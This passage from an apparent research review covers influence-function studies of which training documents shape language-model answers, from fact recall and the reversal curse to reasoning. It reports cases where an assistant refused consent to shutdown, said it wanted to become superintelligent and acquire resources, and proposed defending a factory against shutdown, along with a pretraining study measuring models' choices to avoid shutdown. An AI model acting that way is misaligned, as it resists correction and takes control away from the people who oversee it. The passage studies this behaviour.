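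Among the top-ranked sentences that contained a reflexive pronoun, 96% had the same pronoun as the query. When the query used "himself", for example, these sentences seldom used "herself" or "themselves". This is partly because the scoring method subtracts the incorrect example's score, which emphasizes the one word that differs between the correct and incorrect examples.

For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences named only one of the fact's two entities, and 19% named both. Some imbalance is expected, because sentences about Paris alone are far more common than sentences about Paris and France. But 22% of the top sentences were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to dividing by gradient length, which gives a lot of weight to a single name in a very short text. A smaller share expressed the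 right relation about the wrong entity, or contained a phrase like "capital of" with neither entity.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the model needed the sentences that named both entities in a fact. They removed these sentences for every fact the full model knew. They also removed sentences naming only one of the entities, unless that entity appeared in at least 30,000 sentences. Accuracy on the facts with enough support fell from 18.8% to 15.1% for Common Corpus and from 20.5% to 17.3% for Wikipedia.

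Those small drops are the net result of larger losses and gains. The filtered model lost 261 of the 659 facts that the full Wikipedia model knew, and gained 158 that the full model had got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues explain the gains by reduced competition between answers. With "Warsaw" largely gone from the data, they say, the model could answer "Prague" for the capital of the Czech Republic. Chance probably contributed too, because the two models saw their data in different orders and a fact counted as known only if the model got it right in three different wordings. If all 158 gains were due to chance, and chance caused equally many losses, only about 100 of the 261 losses would be due to the removed sentences.

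### Why shared mentions explain only part of a fact

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) studied the moment when a model first learns a fact. They used OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, whose developers have released checkpoints and training data. For facts that a model learned between two early checkpoints, they went back to the earlier checkpoint, replaced selected documents in the data that followed, and repeated that stretch of training five times.

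When Nadkarni and colleagues replaced every document that mentioned both entities in a fact, the models learned fewer of the targeted facts, but their accuracy stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above the baseline of always giving the most common answer. When they replaced every document that mentioned *either* entity, accuracy was no higher than that baseline. In both cases, accuracy on facts they had not targeted hardly changed.

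The second intervention replaced 17 to 44% of the documents, compared with 0.5 to 4.7% for the first. It may also have removed direct statements that the first one missed, because the search required exact names. For example, a document that calls Paris "the French capital" names Paris but not France. Since Nadkarni and colleagues changed only a short stretch of training, the models could also have learned part of a fact from earlier documents. They also raise the possibility that chains of documents link the two entities, or that the model represents different names in similar ways.

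In the opposite experiment, they moved documents that mention both entities earlier in training. The models learned more of the facts early, but not all of them. Mentioning both entities is a loose criterion, because only a fraction of such documents contained enough information to answer the question.

Many exam questions have no pair of entities to look for, so Nadkarni and colleagues also selected documents by search. For each question, they replaced the 1,000 documents that best matched the question and its answer. On a set of science questions, where guessing would give about 25%, this reduced the smaller model's accuracy from 90% to 48% with BM25, a word search, and to 59% with a search by meaning. Replacing BM25's documents had the larger effect in all six comparisons, which covered three sets of questions and both models. Word search can therefore find documents that affect learning,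 but Nadkarni and colleagues did not compare it with influence scores.

### Faulty scores or indirect learning?

There is good evidence that language models learn facts indirectly. Most facts in the Wikipedia experiment survived the removal of nearly all sentences that named both entities, and the OLMo models learned many facts during a period when no document named both. Attribution can sometimes find these indirect sources, since in Park and colleagues' deletion test, removing the training examples TRAK ranked highest did more damage than removing the examples that state the facts.

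The evidence on grammar is mixed. Sindlinger and colleagues cite an experiment by Misra and Mahowald in which models learned phrases like "a beautiful five days" even though every such phrase had been removed from the training data. They attribute this to related constructions. They also cite an experiment in which Oba and colleagues added invented words to the training data. Models learned to use the right pronoun with a word from direct examples but not from indirect ones.

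The scores are clearly faulty as well. For word order after "which", K-FAC filled half of its top ten places with sentences that had the property, while TrackStar filled 15%, using the same model and queries. A difference that large comes from the methods, not from how the model learned. The podcast for Cadillac and the "Buenos Aires" fragments also look like errors.

The facts that the Wikipedia model lost after filtering do not settle how much of the mismatch is due to error. The removed sentences appear to have been necessary for these facts, and only about a quarter of the top ten sentences for them named both entities. But some of the facts were probably lost by chance, and for rarer entities the removed data included sentences with just one name, which counted as misses. A better test would be to remove the single-name sentences that K-FAC ranked highest, retrain, and compare the damage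 with the damage from removing an equal number of random sentences that name the same entity. Sindlinger and colleagues did not run this test, so it is unclear how many of the 66% were real sources of the facts.

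## What kind of documents influence the answers of larger models?

Sindlinger and colleagues tested only small models. Grosse and colleagues studied four research models at Anthropic, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. They found that in larger models, the highest-scoring documents were related to the answer more abstractly.

"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" used EK-FAC to score a sample of at least 10 million pretraining documents for each of its queries. Some queries were sentences to complete from memory, such as "Inflation is often measured using", with the answer "the Consumer Price Index". Others involved code, arithmetic, translation or role-play.

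Many of the answers came from an early version of Anthropic's AI assistant, a fine-tuned model larger than any of the four. The scores are for pretrained models with no fine-tuning, so they estimate which documents made an answer more likely before fine-tuning began. Those documents explain only part of why the assistant gave the answer.

### From shared words to shared themes

In one query, a user tells the assistant that an experiment is over and asks whether it consents to being shut down. The assistant refuses, saying that it enjoys living and learning and would prefer to "continue existing". For the 810-million-parameter model, the 20 most influential documents all shared short strings of words with the query but had little or no connection to its meaning. One was about bishops in the American colonies, and another was about an Israeli government that had "no right to continue existing".

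For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential document was a scene from the novel *2010: Odyssey Two*, in which the computer Hal says it enjoys working with the crew and asks why they must leave. The second was a story about a man close to dying of thirst in a desert, with no AI in it. Neither shares many words with the query, but both are about loneliness or survival.

Another query was a word problem in which Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, for a total of 72. For the smallest model, Grosse and colleagues show a legal document about the clips that secured an elevator. For the largest model, the most influential document contained a solution to a trigonometry problem, and the second contained sums about how many friends four girls have.

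The table shows examples for other queries. The numbers are influence scores in nats, so a score of 0.1 means that adding a copy of the document to the training data would raise the answer's log-probability by an estimated 0.1.

| Query | 810 million parameters | 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant rejects a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness as "a race to the bottom" | A comment on parody that contains the same phrase (0.681) | An article on designing safe goals for AI agents (0.126) |
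| A joke account of Justin Bieber as Canada's prime minister | A post about Nickelback, a band named in the answer (2.570) | A satire about Brexit (0.096) |
| Binary search code with uninformative variable names | Repeated letters A, B and C (0.149) | Binary search code in another programming language (0.015) |
| Inflation and the Consumer Price Index | A textbook passage that names the index (0.122) | Economics quiz text that names the index (0.055) |

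For simple facts like the last one, the top 100 documents often contained the needed information at every model size.

These examples are not a random sample. For the clips problem, Grosse and colleagues skipped five of the smallest model's documents because they only repeated words such as "add". For the binary search, they chose the largest model's third document because it was an interesting case. They also set aside documents whose influence came almost entirely from one or two tokens. Their measure was

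$$\frac{\|a\|_2}{\|a\|_1} = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_t a_t^2}}{\sum_t |a_t|}$$

where $a_t$ is the influence of token $t$. The ratio is 1 if a single token has all the influence, 0.71 if two tokens share it equally, and 0.58 if three do. They treated anything above 2/3 as spurious, although they do not know whether such documents are errors or real influences. This filter probably makes the results look more thematic than they are. But it applied to every model, so it would not by itself explain the difference between small and large ones. In a separate check, crowdworkers read the top documents for seven queries, knowing nothing else about the experiment, and found most of them relevant.

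Shared words do not fully explain influence in small models either. In *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026) compared EK-FAC with the word search BM25 on six models, none larger than 1.7 billion parameters. They ranked 100,000 documents for each of 100 prompts. For OLMo2-1B, the two methods shared 11% of their top 100 documents, compared with 0.1% for unrelated rankings. The overlap was almost complete for some prompts and zero for others. BM25 can also rank a document highly because of incidental word matches. For a prompt about opening locked doors, it ranked a document on a project management method third, while EK-FAC ranked the same document 9,772nd. Anders and colleagues did not test larger models, so their results do not show whether the overlap shrinks with scale.

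For facts, the effect of scale is unclear. Chang and colleagues found that larger models had more fact-stating passages among their top documents. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite using EK-FAC. The answer appeared in the top 500 documents for 55% of factual questions with a 7-billion-parameter model, but for only 30% with a 35-billion-parameter model. This comparison is weak because the two models had only 16 of their 40 questions in common.

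Larger models may benefit from the same kinds of data as smaller ones, even if the most influential documents change with scale. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models with 40 to 760 million parameters on ten datasets and measured their losses on six tests. The datasets that worked well for small models generally worked well for large ones too, even when the small models used 175 times less computation. The match was weaker on two question-answering tests. This evidence comes from actual training, but it concerns average losses and whole datasets, and the largest model was smaller than the smallest that Grosse and colleagues studied.

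### Many small contributions

Influence is concentrated in the sense that a small share of documents accounts for much of the total. Grosse and colleagues examined the 500 highest scores from a scan of 5 million documents and found that for most queries they followed a power law. Above some cutoff $x_{\min}$, the share of these documents that score higher than $x$ is

$$P(\text{score} > x) = \left(\frac{x}{x_{\min}}\right)^{-(\alpha - 1)}$$

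The paper prints the exponent as $-\alpha$, but its statements about the spread of the scores fit $\alpha - 1$. For the shutdown query, $\alpha$ was 2.28. Of 500 documents above the cutoff, about 206 would score more than twice the cutoff and about 26 more than ten times. If the tail were exponential and also had 206 documents above twice the cutoff, we would expect none above ten times the cutoff.

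For the 22-billion-parameter model, the most influential 1% of documents accounted for between 12% and 52% of all positive influence, depending on the query. This measure is crude because it ignores negative scores, and Grosse and colleagues suspect it understates the concentration.

Even 1% of 5 million documents is 50,000 documents, and each contributed little. For the 52-billion-parameter model, scores above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight queries Grosse and colleagues plotted had a document above 1. Suppose an answer carries 30 nats of information that the model had to learn from its training data. Supplying that much would take 300 documents contributing 0.1 each, or 3,000 contributing 0.01 each. In a 2023 talk on this work, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, Grosse places the result between two extremes, one where a few documents dominate and one where every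 document contributes a little.

The sum is only a linear approximation, which ignores any overlap between what the documents teach.

The maximum scores also depend on how much of the corpus one scans. If the power law for the shutdown query held beyond the sample, scanning ten times as many documents would typically raise the highest score about sixfold. Some documents outside the sample may therefore score above 1. But the larger scan would also find about ten times as many documents with moderate scores, so many documents would still influence the answer.

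A document can also get a low score because of saturation, which happens when the model has already learned its content. Grosse and colleagues ran six queries based on famous quotations, and the top 100 documents all contained nearly the same passage as the query, which is good evidence that the method can detect memorized text. But for the opening sentence of *Anna Karenina*, the top document scored only 0.009, presumably because the model had already learned the sentence from copies like this one. So low scores don't show that an answer came from abstractly related texts, since it may have come from many copies of the same text.

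However, Grosse and colleagues found no clear case of a copied sentence in the assistant's ordinary answers. They looked among documents preselected by keyword search, where copies should be easiest to find.

In all seven comparisons with printed scores, the smallest model's document scored 2 to 27 times as high as the largest model's. This might mean that larger models rely less on any single document. Alternatively, the smallest model may have been worse at predicting the answers, which would leave more room for one document to help.

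### Layers and languages

EK-FAC treats a model's layers as independent, so it can divide each influence score among them. Grosse and colleagues did this for 50 queries on the 52-billion-parameter model and found that the average influence was nearly equal across the lower, middle and upper layers, though individual queries differed. Influence was mostly in the upper layers, closest to the output, for quotations and simple facts, and mostly in the middle layers for mathematics, code and translation.

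Grosse and colleagues then recomputed the scores using only a third of the layers at a time. With the upper or lower layers, the top document for the inflation query mentioned the Consumer Price Index. With the middle layers, it was a list of economic indicators that did not mention the index. Many earlier studies used only the final layer to save computation, so they would probably have missed such matches. Grosse and colleagues' scores have a similar gap because they leave out the attention layers.

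Larger models also showed more influence across languages. Grosse and colleagues took the ten most influential documents for the shutdown query, all in English, and measured their influence on Korean and Turkish translations of the query. They did the same for a query about the composition of water. The influence on the translations was negligible in the smallest model and grew with model size. Grosse and colleagues report that in the largest model it was as strong as the influence on the English originals.

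This partly repeats the earlier finding, because each model had its own top ten documents. The smallest model's documents shared words with the English query, and a Korean translation no longer contains those words. But shared words don't easily explain the largest model's result.

### Why word order matters

The top documents for the query "The first President of the United States was", with the answer "George Washington", consistently mentioned the office before the name. That order might simply be more common in the corpus, so Grosse and colleagues wrote artificial documents about an invented fact: "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff."

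Rewording the sentence barely changed its influence as long as the name came last, but deleting the name reduced the influence to almost zero. When the name came first, the influence was much lower. Deleting everything about the presidency then made no difference, so the remaining influence came from the name alone. Tests with an invented substance called Gleem gave similar results.

The effect also appeared in translation. One document of English sentences, each followed by its Mandarin translation, had a score of 0.116 for an English-to-Mandarin query. When the Mandarin came first in each pair, the score was 0.030, not far above the 0.020 for Mandarin text alone.

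A reversed sentence shares nearly all its words with the original, so influence cannot depend on shared words alone. Grosse and colleagues suggest that word order matters because a model's lower layers process the preceding words and its upper layers predict the next one. "The first President was George Washington" trains the lower layers to represent the office and the upper layers to predict the name. The reversed sentence trains the lower layers to represent the name and the upper layers to predict the office. The two sentences therefore train different parameters, and learning one order need not help with the other.

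These results came from influence scores, which might have missed how models generalize over a full training run. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested the same idea by fine-tuning GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on facts about invented celebrities. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings but always in the same order. The table shows how often the model then answered correctly.

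| Order in the training data | Question in the same order | Question in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

In the reverse direction, the correct name was no more likely than a random one. Training on other facts in both orders did not help. Berglund and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, but they cite an experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li in which models trained from scratch failed in the same way.

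This result is the best confirmation so far of a finding from influence functions, because it came from a separate test that used no influence scores. It also raises another problem for fact-tracing benchmarks, which count every sentence that states a fact as a source, because an attribution method may be right to give a low score to a sentence that states the fact in the reverse order.

Later work suggests that the reversal curse comes from the training objective. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that next-token training on "A is B" directly reinforces predicting B after A, but not A after B. Models are better at recalling the fact in reverse if they learn by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides. But Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that this works only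 if training explicitly makes the model predict A. Their measurements of the models' internal states suggest that the models store the two directions separately rather than as one fact.

### Imitation or planning?

In two other queries, the assistant talked like a dangerous AI. When asked about its goals, it said it wanted to become superintelligent and acquire resources. When asked to think like a superintelligent agent and plan the production of many paperclips, it proposed defending the factory against attempts to shut it down. For the 52-billion-parameter model, nearly all the most influential documents were articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Many discussed a well-known thought experiment about an AI that makes paperclips regardless of the consequences. According to Grosse, the assistant did not respond this way when asked about staplers instead of paperclips.

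Grosse and colleagues conclude that the role-play comes from imitation, in an abstract sense that does not require copying sentences. If it came from planning, they would expect documents about complex plans to be among the most influential, and they saw none there. They call this weak evidence, because an ability to plan could come from so many documents that none would stand out.

Influence functions would probably also miss the formation of complex circuits. If planning depends on such a circuit, the documents that helped build it might score low. Articles about AI risk would probably score high whether or not the model was planning, because they make the words of the answer more likely. The scores are therefore better evidence of where the answer's content came from than of how the model produced it.

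Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such texts directly in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. For one model, they filtered out most discussion of AI, including fiction about characters like Hal. For two others, they added artificial documents equal to about 1% of the data, about AIs behaving badly for one model and well for the other. They then gave the models scenarios in which an AI must choose between two actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

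| Training data | Scenarios covered by the added documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Choosing at random would give 50%, so the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI did not clearly prefer the misaligned action. The other two changes had larger effects, which support the view that training documents about AI shape how a model acts in the role of an AI. The documents about aligned AI also had an effect in scenarios that none of them described, so the model did more than repeat particular stories. But choosing between two given actions does not require a plan, so these results cannot rule out planning.

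Results from Tice and colleagues suggest that pretraining can still matter after fine-tuning, which Grosse and colleagues did not study. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training, including examples of safe behaviour. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on unfiltered data still chose the misaligned action in 34% of the covered scenarios, compared with 9% for the model pretrained with documents about aligned AI.

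## Does reasoning draw on different documents from factual recall?

Few of Grosse and colleagues' queries needed a calculation. In a study posted in 2024 and published in 2025, Ruis and colleagues used the same method to compare reasoning with factual recall.

To work out (7 − 4) × 7, a model might recall two calculations it has read, 7 − 4 = 3 and 3 × 7 = 21, or apply a method that works for any numbers. If it recalls the calculations, the most influential documents should contain them. If it applies a method, those documents should instead contain *procedural knowledge*, which is text that shows how to do something, such as a worked solution or a piece of code. In a post about the study, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues report that the first author expected to find recall.

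### Eighty questions and 5 million documents

Ruis and colleagues studied two Command R models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, trained on the same data. Each model answered 40 factual questions, half of them wrongly, and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions came from tasks on which the models had scored at least 80% in a larger trial. The smaller model got 20 two-step sums, the larger one got 20 linear equations, and both got the same 20 questions about slopes. A slope question gives two points on a line, $(x_1, y_1)$ and $(x_2, y_2)$, and asks for

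$$\frac{y_2 - y_1}{x_2 - x_1}$$

For the points (94, 62) and (95, 19), the slope is −43.

Each query included the model's whole worked solution. Ruis and colleagues used EK-FAC to score 5 million pretraining documents of 512 tokens each, sampled from every batch of the training run. To make long solutions easier to compare with short answers, they divided each score by the number of nats in the model's reply, which measures how unpredictable the reply was to the model. For example, a document that adds 0.2 to the log-probability of a 20-nat reply contributes 0.01 per nat.

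Ruis and colleagues tested the scores by retraining, but only on fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 reading-comprehension examples, then repeated the fine-tuning without the 2,000 highest-scoring examples. Over five runs, accuracy averaged 38%, compared with 43% when they chose which examples to remove by a dot product of gradients and 57% when they chose at random. So the scores can identify examples that matter for accuracy, at least in large groups. A similar test on pretraining data would have taken far more computation.

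### Worked methods instead of answers

Ruis and colleagues used keywords and a larger language model to search the top 500 documents for each question's answer, then checked the matches by hand. For reasoning questions, they also counted an answer as found if its steps appeared in separate documents.

| Answer found in the top 500 documents | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
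| Factual questions | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning questions | 7.4% | 0% |

According to the post, these are shares of the questions that the model answered correctly, so 55% is 11 questions out of 20 and 7.4% is two questions. The larger model's figure may be lower because its factual questions were more obscure, such as what year the Beinecke Library opened.

For slope questions, the high-ranking documents often showed how to calculate a slope. Ruis and colleagues found 20 such documents, 7 in code and 13 in equations. One was a JavaScript function that takes any two points and returns the equation of the line through them. At least one of these documents was in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger one.

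Even when a high-ranking document contained an answer, the answer may not have been the reason for its rank. A page of order-of-operations practice problems that included the step 5 − 3 = 2 ranked second for (5 − 3) × 12. But the page was in the top ten for 11 of the 20 two-step sums, most of which did not need that step. In contrast, a pest-control page saying that housefly larvae are called maggots was in the top ten only for the question about housefly larvae.

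Ruis and colleagues searched part of the sample to check whether it contained the answers to the reasoning questions. For 13 of the 20 two-step sums, they found steps in documents ranked outside the top 500. For one sum they found both steps, in documents ranked 896,542nd and 4,997,351st. For slopes and linear equations, they found only three steps outside the top 500. The evidence against recall therefore comes mainly from two-step arithmetic, because the sample may have contained few answers to the other tasks that could have ranked highly.

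Code was also prominent. Documents from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were 50 times as common in the smaller model's top 50 for reasoning questions as in its training data, and 62 times as common for the larger model. However, code was similarly overrepresented among the documents that made the solutions *less* likely, and was also overrepresented for control questions that needed no reasoning. This shows that code strongly affects such replies, but not that it improves a model's reasoning.

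Experiments that vary the training data give mixed results on how code affects reasoning. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* reports that code has only a limited effect on reasoning in general, though a core subset of the data helps with complex mathematics. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* finds that even corrupted code remains competitive as training data if it keeps its surface regularities. This suggests that some of the benefit of code comes from its structure rather than from correct procedures.

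### One document, many questions

If a document teaches a method, it should help with every question that needs the method, whatever the numbers. Ruis and colleagues tested this by correlating the scores of all 5 million documents between pairs of questions. For pairs of factual questions, the average correlation was 0.06 with the smaller model and 0.03 with the larger one. For pairs of slope questions, it was 0.32 with the smaller model. Some pairs had much higher correlations. With the larger model, the correlation was 0.89 between a question about the line through (94, 62) and (95, 19) and one about the line through (90, 20) and (94, 64), although the numbers and answers were different.

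The correlations were limited to questions of the same type. A document's effect on answers about linear equations did not predict its effect on answers about slopes, so the study found no evidence of documents that help with reasoning in general.

Similar wording could also produce such correlations. To check, Ruis and colleagues wrote control questions that looked like the others but needed no reasoning, such as "The slope of the line is -22. What is the slope of the line?" For each type of reasoning question, they found the highest correlation with any of the questions used for comparison, then counted how many of the 190 pairs among that type's 20 questions had a higher correlation.

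| Task | Model | Pairs above the highest comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 35 billion | 138 |
| Slopes | 7 billion | 120 |
| Two-step sums | 7 billion | 84 |
| Linear equations | 35 billion | 34 |

Ruis and colleagues conclude that superficial similarities explain most of the correlation for linear equations. That leaves three of the four cases as evidence for procedural knowledge.

Formatting matters in those three cases too. Two of the smaller model's slope solutions followed the same steps and reached the same answer, −22, but one had fewer line breaks. Their correlation was 0.55, well below the roughly 0.9 typical of solutions with identical steps and formatting. Two control questions that involve no reasoning, one about children on a bus and the other about marbles in a jar, still had a correlation of 0.38.

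The control questions cannot fully separate procedure from format, because their replies were not laid out as multi-step calculations. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, varied the two independently in fine-tuning examples. They took questions from five benchmarks and rewrote each to take different kinds of answer, such as true or false, a letter from A to D, or structured data. The cosine similarity of the gradients, corrected for noise, was about 0.4 for different benchmarks with the same kind of answer, and about zero for the same benchmark with different kinds of answer. The pattern held in eight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters.

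This result is a reason to doubt that a high correlation comes from the procedure alone, but it doesn't refute Ruis and colleagues. Kim and colleagues compared gradients without a Hessian, their answers contained no worked steps, and they note that influence on a model's own replies is a different object of study. Format and procedure also overlap in a worked solution, since a line that sets out the change in $y$ over the change in $x$ is part of both. One could learn more by having the model solve the same slope problems in continuous prose and in numbered steps, and checking whether the correlations persist.

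The two models' scores were almost uncorrelated, with an average correlation of 0.02 across the 36 questions they had in common. The highest was 0.19, for a question about the capital of Belgium, to which both models gave the same reply. Ruis and colleagues suggest that the larger model learns different things from the same documents, in line with Grosse and colleagues' findings on scale. Errors in either model's scores would also lower the correlation. The rankings agreed more near the top, where six of the documents with slope calculations were in the top 100 for both models.

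### Smaller contributions, slightly more concentrated

Individual documents generally contributed less per nat to reasoning than to factual answers. Total influence also varied less across reasoning questions than across factual ones. Ruis and colleagues take this to mean that factual answers depend on specific, infrequent documents, which a random sample may or may not contain, while reasoning depends on a more general set of documents.

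The control questions also had larger and more variable scores than the reasoning questions, even when the prompt supplied a made-up fact and so no recall from training was needed. Large scores are therefore not specific to recall. Reply length may partly explain the difference in scores, because a document that helps with only a few tokens of a long solution will score lower per nat than one that helps with every token of a short answer.

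For the larger model, influence was slightly more concentrated in the top documents for reasoning than for factual recall, although one might expect facts to depend on a few documents and reasoning on many. Among the top 500 documents for questions the model answered correctly, the score at rank $r$ was roughly proportional to $r^{-0.36}$ for reasoning and $r^{-0.32}$ for facts. On these curves, the 500th document scores 11% as much as the first for reasoning and 14% as much for facts. The smaller model showed a similar but weaker difference, which disappeared when Ruis and colleagues included the questions it got wrong.

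This is compatible with each document contributing less. Suppose a factual answer has a total positive influence of 10 units per nat, with 2 from the top 500 documents. A worked solution has a total of 4, with 1 from the top 500. The top documents then contribute half as much to the worked solution, but they account for 25% of its positive influence instead of 20%.

Ruis and colleagues offer two explanations for why influence is more concentrated for reasoning than for facts. First, a model may have to see a fact many times to memorise it, which would spread the influence over many documents. In support of this, they found answers to factual questions 30 times in the smaller model's top documents, often several times for one question. Second, web pages and news make up most of the pretraining data and are more likely to contain relevant facts than relevant calculations, so the useful documents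 for factual questions may extend further down the ranking.

Ruis and colleagues also consider whether noise could explain the difference between reasoning and factual questions. The reasoning question with the steepest decline was about a slope, but its top document was about a 1946 lunar eclipse. No other question had an unrelated top document, though irrelevant documents appeared more often in the larger model's rankings than in the smaller one's. They argue that noise should affect both kinds of question equally.

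The difference is small, and either explanation could be right. But the difference weakens the argument that reasoning must be general because its influence is spread more widely. Better evidence for generality is that the same documents help with many questions and that some of them demonstrate the method.

### Missing documents and memorised sums

Ruis and colleagues point out that the models might instead be recalling answers from documents so rare that the sample missed them, which would reverse their conclusion. The top-ranked documents would then be only the most influential of a relatively unimportant set.

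Suppose a corpus has 5 trillion tokens. A sample of 2.5 billion tokens contains one document in 2,000. If 2,000 documents in the corpus are relevant to a question, the sample will contain one of them on average. The probability that it contains none of $n$ relevant documents is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{2000}\right)^n \approx e^{-n/2000}$$

If the answer depended on just 20 documents, the sample would have a 99% chance of missing all of them. With 2,000 relevant documents, that chance would fall to 37%, and with 200,000, the sample would contain about 100 of them. The study therefore provides much more evidence about widespread sources than about rare ones.

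Ruis and colleagues consider the rare-document explanation unlikely. The documents they found were clearly relevant, the scores correlated within tasks, and the control questions mostly did not show the same pattern. It would also be strange for a model to learn such simple arithmetic from rare documents. The last point is convincing for the two-step sums, which used numbers from 0 to 20, because a large corpus must contain steps like 5 − 3 = 2 many times. It is less convincing for equations and slopes, where the steps are less common.

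Very common documents raise the opposite problem, saturation. If a model has been trained on "5 − 3 = 2" thousands of times, each copy probably has a low score. Saturation alone does not explain the difference between facts and sums, since the height of Mount Everest is also common knowledge, yet documents stating it ranked first, fourth, sixth and seventh for that question. But in a worked solution, the model may predict each result with near certainty and the phrasing of the steps with less. The query gradient would then mostly reflect the phrasing. Ruis and colleagues found that the particular numbers hardly affected the correlations. They suggest that the attention layers, which EK-FAC leaves out, may determine the numbers.

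A model could therefore learn a method from worked examples but memorise the basic sums it uses. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), which used K-FAC to edit a model's weights, gives some evidence for this division. In one word problem, the edited model wrote exactly the same chain of reasoning as the original but got the calculation wrong. Its score on a set of mathematics questions fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its score on computer science questions stayed at about 26%. The paper leaves open whether the model had memorised the arithmetic or whether precise calculation depends on a few narrowly used directions in the weights.

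Command R's pretraining data are private, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis on the same models. Open models allow more direct tests. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 after replacing 0.09% of its training data with mathematical reasoning problems in arithmetic modulo 23, where the numbers start again from 0 after 22. The new model did significantly better on such problems than the original. It also solved a problem that needed 11 steps, although such problems in its training data needed at most 10.

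This experiment supports the main claim of Ruis and colleagues without using influence scores, because the model could not have recalled an 11-step solution from data that contained none. It does not show that models learn methods from ordinary web text in the same way. Lee and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, in which models combined operations in an order they had never seen, has the same limitation.

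Some procedures may even help with other kinds of text. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that models trained first on abstract, structured data later learned better from ordinary language, code and mathematics. That goes further than Ruis and colleagues, who found shared influence only within a single type of problem.

### Reasoning in fine-tuning data

Ruis and colleagues did not score fine-tuning data, but developers now often teach reasoning by fine-tuning models on long solutions written by stronger models. Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025) applied EK-FAC to such data in *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, using a method they call Infra. They used the average log-likelihood of 100 correct solutions as their query, which is closer to measuring an ability than to explaining one answer.

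Kou and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on a mixture of mathematics and programming examples. For each subject, the most influential examples came mainly from that subject, but many examples from the other also had substantial scores. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 17,000 long solutions. On average, hard problems of both kinds contributed most to mathematics, and easy programming problems contributed most to programming.

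To test this, they replaced easy mathematics problems with hard ones and hard programming problems with easy ones, keeping the total at 17,000. They also tried the reverse. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved on two years of AIME, a mathematics competition, and on a programming benchmark.

| Model and training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
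| 7 billion, original | 10.0 | 6.7 | 33.8 |
| 7 billion, harder mathematics and easier code | 20.0 | 16.7 | 35.3 |
| 7 billion, the opposite | 13.0 | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| 14 billion, original | 20.0 | 13.3 | 45.3 |
| 14 billion, harder mathematics and easier code | 23.0 | 23.3 | 45.5 |
| 14 billion, the opposite | 20.0 | 23.3 | 43.8 |

The recommended mixture did best or tied for best on every test, but the evidence is weaker than the doubled AIME score suggests. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so the rise from 10% to 20% is three more correct answers. The opposite mixture also matched or beat the original on AIME for both models, which is unexpected given the influence scores. The programming results fit the influence scores better, although the gains over the original data were small.

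Kou and colleagues also scored individual sentences in the solutions by removing each one and measuring how much the influence of the whole example changed. Sentences in which the solver looks for another approach after reaching the right answer had a positive influence, though other researchers had considered them wasteful overthinking. When Kou and colleagues cut all such passages and retrained the model, its score on a set of 500 mathematics problems fell from 77.2% to 73.8%, and its programming score fell from 33.8% to 32.0%. Some of the loss may have come from training on less text.

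The most influential tokens in mathematical solutions were mostly connectives such as "Wait", "However" and "Therefore". In programming solutions, they were headings, code-block markers and function definitions. These tokens organise the reasoning rather than state results, which fits the idea that models learn procedures. But they are also the most visible part of a solution's format, so Kim and colleagues' objection applies here too.

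Kou and colleagues had no factual questions for comparison, so their results cannot show whether reasoning and recall differ in fine-tuning. They do show that influence scores can help choose reasoning data. *Influence functions for efficient data selection in reasoning* also reports that selecting worked solutions by influence gave better results in mathematics than selecting them by predictability or similarity of meaning, as long as the models came from the same family.

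Models also learn to reason through reinforcement learning, in which they write their own solutions and receive rewards for good ones. These solutions change as the model improves, so there is no fixed set to score for influence. In *Understanding Data Influence in Reinforcement Finetuning*, Tan, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced what they describe as the first influence estimator for this kind of training.

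## How can an ability, rather than one answer, be traced?

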